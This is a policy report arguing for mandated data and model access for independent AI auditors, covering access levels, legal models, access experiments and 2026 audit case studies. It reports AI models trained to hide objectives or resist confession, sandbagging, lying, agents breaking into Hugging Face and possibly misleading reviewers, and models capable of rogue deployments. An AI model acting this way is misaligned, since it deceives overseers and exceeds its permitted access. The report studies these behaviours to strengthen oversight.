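# Mandated Data and Model Access for Independent AI Auditors

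## What AI auditors need and what a duty not to block access would change

An AI auditor is a person or body outside the company that built an AI system who tests the system or checks the company's claims about it. Some auditors look for unfair treatment, such as a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one group. Others look for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, or check that the safeguards a developer advertises exist and work. Papers and laws often call auditors "evaluators". In early December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They include five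 dated commitments, none of which covers what the auditor may see.

In two other industries, legislators addressed a similar gap by imposing a duty on whoever held the data. US law forbids hospitals, record-software vendors and health data networks from interfering with access to electronic health records. EU law requires banks to share a customer's account data with outside services the customer has chosen. A comparable duty not to block access would forbid AI developers from interfering with a qualified auditor's access to defined information, with listed exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because patients and bank customers ask for data about themselves, while an auditor asks for a company's own property on the public's behalf.

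### Four levels of access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer tunes in training. To answer a question, the model computes intermediate values, called activations, and from these a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access by how much of this they can reach. It takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds a fourth level for the material around the model.

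| Level | What the auditor can reach | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Does a hiring model score equally qualified men and women differently? |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations | How likely is a harmful reply that the model almost never gives? |
| White-box | Weights, activations and architecture | Does the model register a user's politics internally, so that it could pander to them? |
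| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents, internal test results and staff | Did the training data contain child-abuse material? |

Inputs and outputs may well be enough to answer the hiring question. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, makes the same point about discrimination in general. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have, since it yields evidence about the actual system. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but there are too many possible inputs to prove that none does.

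Output probabilities help auditors detect rare failures. If a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sends 1,000 queries will miss it about nine times in ten. If she can read the probabilities and already has the reply's wording in mind, she can compute its chance directly. Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with the question of whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect conversations in which the model does not pander, but one who also sees activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them, although that inference is only as reliable as the classifier. Access to training data can expose harmful material, and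 Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

Researchers disagree about the boundaries between the levels in the table. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) as a white-box technique, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access. A statute that promised "grey-box access" without defining it would leave the parties to dispute whether it included fine-tuning.

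The levels also leave out time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had a week or less, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power matter too. How much any of these helps depends on the task, according to measurements in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

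### Hired, appointed and uninvited auditors

Audit manuals distinguish between first-, second- and third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that some writers call a consultant paid by the developer a third party and others do not. It is simpler to classify AI audits by who gives the auditor access.

The developer hires some auditors itself, choosing them, paying them and writing the contract. The December pledges follow this arrangement. Raji and colleagues found that such auditors get access "only on the audited target's terms". Their example is HireVue, a vendor of automated job interviews, whose auditor reviewed documents on a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. More access would not fix the problems that arise when the audited company pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues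 cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the factories they inspected, paid them.

In some industries, the state appoints the auditor or sends its own staff. Inspectors of US nursing homes visit the premises, read clinical records and interview people, and the home cannot choose its inspectors. The arrangement for AI is weaker so far, because the government chooses the tester but the developer must still sign an agreement. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, works through such agreements and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central.

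Academics, journalists and campaign groups also audit systems uninvited, testing whatever the public can reach. They have a good record. Before the Gender Shades study of commercial face recognition, the US standards agency's regular tests had not measured differences between demographic groups. When they did, the agency found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Uninvited auditors also have the least protection. Raji and colleagues note that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. AI companies can respond more quietly by restricting a tester's account, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* observes.

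### Why the developer decides

Most useful access starts with a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes custom agreements that are rarely made public and that let developers influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says that it supports assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The pattern has held even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues note that when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, the only outside investigation kept to seven questions agreed beforehand.

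Dependence can also shape what auditors are willing to look for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on researchers who rely on industry resources and feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. This effect is hard to measure because an audit nobody attempted leaves no record, but the incentive is clear. Casper and colleagues argue that, without legal requirements, developers also have strong reasons to limit what auditors see. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

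Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Even limited access can leak trade secrets, since an outsider who sees output probabilities can sometimes work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, accept that many details are legitimately confidential. Access can also compromise privacy. An auditor who checks a lending model for discrimination may need loan applicants' personal data, and chat logs can be even more intimate. Security is the most serious concern, because a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses or a copy of the weights could help an attacker. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

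Other reasons for refusing access deserve less sympathy. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reports that leading developers withhold training data because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. A company that fears a copyright suit has a reason to keep its data secret, but the public has little reason to want that secrecy. Outsiders may be unable to tell a refusal on such grounds from one on security grounds, and an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill is badly placed to find out which it is.

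### Three legal forms

Legislators can take the decision away from the developer in more than one way.

A right to request access lets a specified group of people ask for access and obliges the holder to answer. American patients have had such a right since the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The Regulatory Review's *Open Data, Closed Doors?* recounts that their access was often limited in practice for the next twenty years.

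An inspection power lets a public authority demand access for itself or for experts it appoints. Nursing-home inspectors have this power. A recent proposal for AI, Leicht's *Send Them In*, would have government keep a few people from an outside organisation permanently inside each leading lab, where they would read its internal chat and logs and ask to talk to executives.

A duty not to block access regulates the conduct of whoever holds the information. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added such a duty to patients' existing right of access by prohibiting "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information.

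A case from Raji and colleagues shows why the difference between a right to request access and a duty not to block it matters. Social scientists arranged to work with Facebook on its data. Facebook did not refuse them, but it replied late, released incomplete data, and provided no clear data dictionary (the key that explains what each column means), so the researchers could not decipher what they had. Researchers with only a right to request access would have to argue that this conduct amounted to a refusal. Under a duty not to block access, the delay and the missing dictionary could each be a breach.

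A duty not to block access, though, only helps auditors who are already entitled to access. Patients had a right to their records when Congress banned interference, but AI auditors in most places have no such right. Under the EU's open banking rules, banks must share a customer's account data with third parties the customer authorises. The EU's 2015 payments directive ordered banks to provide the technical connections, usually APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another), as Georgetown University's *Open Banking* (2025) explains. An AI law would probably need both to create access and to forbid obstructing it.

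### Early calls for mandated access

Deborah Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the best-known early proposal in October 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) lists its parts: a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors know where to look; an oversight board to certify auditors and set standards; and mandated data access for certified auditors through a regulator. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, share its existing access with qualified outsiders, who would legally be relying on the agency's power to inspect.

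In March 2024, the US agency NTIA reported in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that commenters saw lack of access as one of the chief barriers to AI accountability. It cautiously described government's role as "facilitating" access. Some commenters wanted more. A Stanford centre recommended mandated researcher access, but mediated by the provider's consent, which seems to leave providers with a veto. ARC, a research group, pointed to bank supervision, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

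Since then the debate has moved towards compulsory audits. In September 2026 a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A requirement to undergo an audit does not by itself determine what the auditor can access.

Published proposals for AI auditors seem not to have used the health-records ban or open banking as a model. The closest is *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which cites open banking as a precedent for keeping platforms such as Slack and Reddit open to AI tools, though its concern is competition. *Access Denied* (2025) proposes much of what a duty not to block does, without using that name. The audited firm would have to justify any restriction, and commercial interest alone would not suffice.

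### Whose information it is

One reason for the silence may be that ownership differs between open banking and AI auditing. In open banking, the customer authorises a third party, which then requests the data from the bank, as Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* describes. This consent settles who may receive the data and whose records are at issue, and it answers much of the privacy objection. A model's weights have no equivalent of the customer, so the law itself would have to say which auditors qualify and what they may examine. The developer could fairly object that the state is giving strangers access to the developer's most valuable asset.

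The reply is weaker than it sounds, because auditing and inspection offer ample precedent for access to a firm's own information. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems outside AI, from organic food to clinical trials, and all had some mechanism for accessing otherwise confidential information. Companies with public shareholders routinely open their books to auditors. Health records and banking instead offer experience with holders who must share information but would rather not.

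A few kinds of AI information do resemble a patient's file. A user could authorise an auditor to read her chat history, and some of NTIA's commenters wanted individuals to be able to check training datasets for their own personal data or copyrighted work. Such access would show how a system had treated particular people, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

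### Seven elements of a duty not to block

Lawmakers writing any such duty have to answer the same seven questions, and two laws with the same name can differ on all of them. The health-records ban offers an example.

1. Who is bound? The ban covers health care providers, developers of certified health software, and the exchanges and networks that carry records, as American College of Cardiology's *Information Blocking* summarises it. An AI law would start with developers, but cloud hosts and companies that build products on a model may hold the logs an auditor needs.

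2. What information does it cover? In health the answer is electronic health information. For AI it could be one of the four access levels or, more safely, a list of items, together with a minimum of time and queries.

3. Who may ask? A patient is easy to identify. An auditor needs a licence, a certificate or an appointment, and whoever grants these controls the gate. A narrow answer shuts out the uninvited auditors who have found so much.

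4. What conduct does it forbid? The health ban reaches any practice likely to interfere with access, and it applies different tests of what the actor knew to different kinds of actor. AI equivalents might include slow replies, low query limits, account closures and a veto over publication.

5. Which exceptions apply? Congress left these to the health department, which identifies "reasonable and necessary activities" by regulation, according to MGMA's *Information Blocking Toolkit for Medical Groups*, a trade association's guide. Trade secrets, privacy and security would all be candidates for AI. If they are broad enough, the developer's discretion returns under another heading.

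6. Who enforces it? The health department's inspector general investigates complaints. AI has no obvious counterpart, and the enforcer would need enough technical skill to tell a real security objection from a pretext.

7. What is the penalty? Fines are the usual answer. For an audit before release, though, timing may matter more than size. If the auditor has 20 business days and the case takes two years, a fine punishes the developer long after the model has shipped, and the public still has no audit. An enforcer who could order access within days, or hold up the release, would be more use to the auditor.

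## Experiments on how much access changes what an audit finds

A law that lists what an auditor may demand needs a basis for that list, which until recently was mostly argument. In 2024, Casper and colleagues identified the access that each auditing technique requires. With queries alone, an auditor can run standard tests and try to provoke failures, either by hand or by automated trial and error. Output probabilities help guide the search for failures. Auditors need deeper access to fine-tune a model to bring out dormant abilities, study its internal mechanisms, or attack it using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output.

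Casper and colleagues also argued that black-box results can mislead. An auditor sees only the answers to the queries she chooses, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model, so she can't tell which one stopped a harmful reply. Their comparison is relevant to drafting a law because an auditor who can run any process on a model, but cannot copy its weights, can still use every analytical technique on their list.

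The list shows what each level of access permits, but not how many more problems auditors find with more access. Researchers have since tried to measure that by planting faults in models and seeing which auditors find them.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit biases in the automated graders that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how four human teams then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, including one with access to the weights and training data. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This suggests that greater access helps auditors, but one query-only team is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of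 the training data.

The main follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had less clear-cut results. The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

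The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% with the best tool, which was a black-box tool. It used a second AI model to write varied fragments of plain text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly reduced the agent's success on the models with the strongest training against confession.

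Part of the problem was the agent's lack of skill. In one case, an activation-reading tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools' findings, so the benchmark may understate how much white-box access would help a better auditor. Lack of skill was probably not the whole problem, though. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that human auditors with access to internals correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities for only one of five models, and for two of five once they could also train the models.

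*AuditBench* shows that "black-box access" is too vague a term for a statute. The chat interface and the best tool both count as black-box, but their results differed by more than 20 percentage points. A developer could give auditors the same chat window that customers use and truthfully call it black-box access.

### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal and colleagues ask how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs, and whether plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Their method has five main steps.

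1. Choose an audit question whose answer the researchers already know, and a score for the auditor's accuracy.
2. Build a stand-in for the auditor. This is a small neural network, called a probe, which takes in whatever the auditor can see and produces a finding. The researchers train it on examples with known answers and test it on others.
3. Set up a grid with three axes. Access starts with the model's answer, adds raw scores or word probabilities, and then adds activations from the model's hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts. Compute is the size of the probe.
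4. Train and score probes at every point on the grid. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the random starting points.
5. Draw level curves, which join combinations with equal scores as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. If a curve connects "much access, little data" with "little access, much data", one can replace the other. If it runs parallel to an axis, more of that resource buys nothing.

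The scores are lower bounds, since a better probe might score higher with the same access. "Compute" here excludes running the audited model, which can be a large part of a real auditor's costs.

| Audit question | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
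| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

### Fairness: more queries beat deeper access

Each classifier in the fairness task takes five inputs, one of which is group membership, and answers yes or no. The auditor estimates the gap between the two groups' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smaller probes, going from 4 to 100 queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the auditor deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

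Sampling error explains most of this. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone if she has enough of them. Suppose about half of each group gets a yes. If she counts the answers for 50 people per group, her estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, because the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. To bring that down to one point, she needs about 5,000 people per group. A developer that capped her at 100 queries would therefore help her more by raising the cap than by showing her a hidden layer.

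The developer could also do some of the evaluation. In a protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the developer evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases to support a statistical claim, and the auditor rechecks only on the order of 1/g, where g is roughly the size of error the auditor wants to catch. For an error of one percentage point, the auditor would check about 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. This saves the most work when a human has to judge each case. A law that relied on such protocols would have to require the developer to carry out its part of the evaluation.

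Querying a model can also reveal specific flaws, at least in simple models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on stroke patients' records to predict death or dependency, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies, for example, treated a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could query the models but not look inside them, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks. With the weights, Astra's description of the networks reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their scores, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

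This is good evidence against the view that black-box audits are always weak, but the conditions were favorable. The models had only 25 inputs and returned precise numerical scores, which Goyal and colleagues would count as one step above bare answers. The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. Astra also reported many problems, which someone would have to sort through. Of its checkable reports, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set beforehand, mostly because the irregularity was real but small. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

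### Swapped answers: outputs alone reveal nothing

The second task models a developer who might cheat during an audit. The auditor asks how a classifier treats one case, and a cheating developer returns the result for a similar case that gets the opposite decision. The probe must distinguish these swapped responses from honest ones.

Goyal and colleagues score this task by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC differs from the share of correct verdicts, which also depends on how common cheating is and how suspicious a response must look before the auditor objects.

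With only the yes-or-no answer, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because the answer alone reveals nothing about the case that produced it. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added another 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and preserves more of what the model was processing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

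How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When the researchers stopped matching each substitute to the original case by the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might forge the activations or run a different model for the auditor. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than one answer. That seems right, but they did not test it, because their simulated developer always handed over genuine activations from the wrong case.

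This task used toy classifiers, but it may still matter for legislation. Lawmakers who forbid developers from blocking access assume that some are reluctant to grant it, and a reluctant developer has a motive to hide problems from the auditor. Internal access then lets the auditor check the developer's conduct as well as the model.

### Lies: one hidden layer replaces many transcripts, sometimes

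The third task uses four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. In one lie, Llama said Bishkek was not a city but a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its average AUROC across the four models, at the largest probe size, was as follows:

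| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from that one layer. Using a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

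On Mistral, more transcripts could make up for not seeing a hidden layer. The probe scored 0.883 with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts, and 0.884 with one hidden layer and 180 transcripts. If Mistral's developer refused to show the layer, an auditor could reasonably accept about 17 times as much data instead. The same substitution would work badly on Qwen, where the probe scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, but 0.983 with one layer and only 100 transcripts. An auditor can't work out how much extra data would replace a hidden layer for a particular model unless someone with full access has already measured it.

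The high scores also depend on the auditor knowing what sort of lie to expect. Goyal and colleagues tested their trained probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user who had stated a harmful purpose, Llama's probe did worse with full access (0.49) than with word probabilities (0.57). Using more transcripts often lowered scores as well. The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise a model under orders to lie, which helps little when a model lies for another reason. Nobody labels the lies in advance in a real audit, so 0.67 seems a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probes would perform there.

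### Matching access to the audit question

Proposals for access levels came before most of these measurements. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues set out three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, each combining access to the model with information about it. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 offers grey-box access and substantial information for models with significant jumps in capability. AL3 offers white-box access and comprehensive information, for example where the decision to release a model depends on the results. They based the levels on published research, expert discussions and the wording of the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They matched the levels to three standards in the code.

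Letting the covered information depend on the audit question is a better rule for audit law than a single ladder of access. A ladder is easy to write into a contract or a regulation, and for dangerous capabilities it makes sense to ask for more access as the stakes rise, but it fits the evidence poorly as a general model. A fairness audit of a very powerful model may need thousands of queries and no internals, while an auditor checking for swapped answers may need internals even for a minor update. The law could guarantee numerical scores and a minimum number of queries for fairness audits, and activations computed on the auditor's own inputs for checking claims that a developer could fake.

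The experiments don't justify writing their numbers into a statute. Goyal and colleagues used toy classifiers for two tasks and open-weight models for the third, and they knew the right answers throughout. No real developer stalled, narrowed the scope or disputed the findings. Apart from the training data in the 2025 game, the experiments provide almost no evidence about outside-the-box access. Nobody has measured what an auditor gains from internal test results, logs or a conversation with the engineers, though for some questions these may be more useful than access to a model's hidden layers.

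Limiting access to what a stated question requires also has a weakness, because some auditors don't yet know what they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, the most useful tool depended on the hidden behaviour and on how the model had acquired it, and an auditor would know neither at the start. Under such a rule, the developer could refuse her the access she needed to investigate anything beyond her first guess. She would do better with broad query access from the beginning and a right to ask for more as her suspicions became more specific. If the developer then offered extra transcripts instead of access to a hidden layer, the auditor should decide whether they were good enough.

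## Audits carried out on the developer's terms

The researchers in those experiments decided how much their simulated auditors could see, but in a real audit the developer decides, usually in a private contract. During 2026, however, several auditors published the terms they had worked under. These few accounts can show how a particular restriction affected a particular audit, but not how often developers refuse to be audited, because they cover only developers that agreed.

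### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company asked outsiders from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three investigators' terms of access in unusual detail.

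On 29 July the auditors agreed with OpenAI to spend two days at its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised problems with the data in two successive reports to the company. They had spent six days there by the time they published on 26 August.

The agreement confined the investigators to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions in a plan for investigating such incidents that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement omitted three topics from METR's plan: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.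 The investigators could also say very little about OpenAI itself, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator control of an internal software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. According to OpenAI's public account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Investigators free to choose their own dates would probably have wanted to look at the periods before and after those dates as well.

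Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and made nine researchers available for questions. It also let them use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, for free, with some safeguards removed so that the model would not refuse to analyse hacking. The investigators took no payment, but they estimate that their free use of the model was worth about $400,000.

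The return visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way is a poor guide to how many agents joined in and what the others were doing. On the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check the larger set for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor without access to both the board and the transcripts would have had to rely on the developer's account of what the set covered.

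The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators had rich outside-the-box access to the incident without even black-box access to the most important model. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves, although they could ask for more datasets and several times received them.

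Six days was also far too short for three people to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments) each, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and judging the behaviour it reviewed too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

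### Praise for the precedent, criticism of the terms

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some context on how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

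In a blog post, Greenblatt (2026) called the exercise an excellent precedent. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding data during a busy period, while the company was still conducting its own investigation.

Critics online blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One critic wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators require such access after sufficiently severe incidents.

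The praise for how OpenAI behaved within the terms is compatible with the criticism of the terms themselves. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which Fortune (2026) reported was 37 pages long. The outside investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was out of scope. The account did receive some checking, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But OpenAI had engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser, and the investigators who published separately could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

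In a footnote that is harder to reconcile with the praise, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They knew that their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said that this affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the footnote is direct evidence of a pressure that usually goes unrecorded, and it comes from auditors who had declined payment and had every reason to appear independent. Auditors would have less reason to worry about offending a developer that could not legally refuse the next investigation.

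### Four developers in one study

Three months earlier, METR had published a broader study, the Frontier Risk Report, with the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before outsiders know the models exist. METR concluded that models at all four companies could already start small "rogue deployments", in which a model pursues goals of its own, such as acquiring more computing power. David Rein, a METR researcher, worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer (someone who tests a system by attacking it) and found several weaknesses that a model could exploit.

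This went further than METR's earlier work. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Rein could look for weaknesses himself, whereas an auditor who relies on documents and answers depends on the developer having noticed a weakness and on somebody mentioning it.

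Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their developers, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside auditors often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. The paper points out that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring audits only before public release might have missed it.

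Four companies are a better sample than one, but these four chose to take part. They did not include SpaceX or Nvidia, which have since agreed with the White House to hire auditors, or any Chinese developer. METR's findings may not hold for the companies that stayed out, which may well be the ones whose internal controls most need outside review.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to pace the development of the most advanced models, starting by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord under which developers would work with independent auditors.

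Neither pledge settled what employee-like access meant. An engineer at an AI company can usually read internal chat, talk to any colleague and look things up without explaining why, but she can't publish what she learns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

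### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first major findings from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had worked there for more than eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

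METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the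 company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This is the strongest case for voluntary access. METR learned something that readers of the public report could not, and it published a disagreement with Anthropic. Brinsa notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

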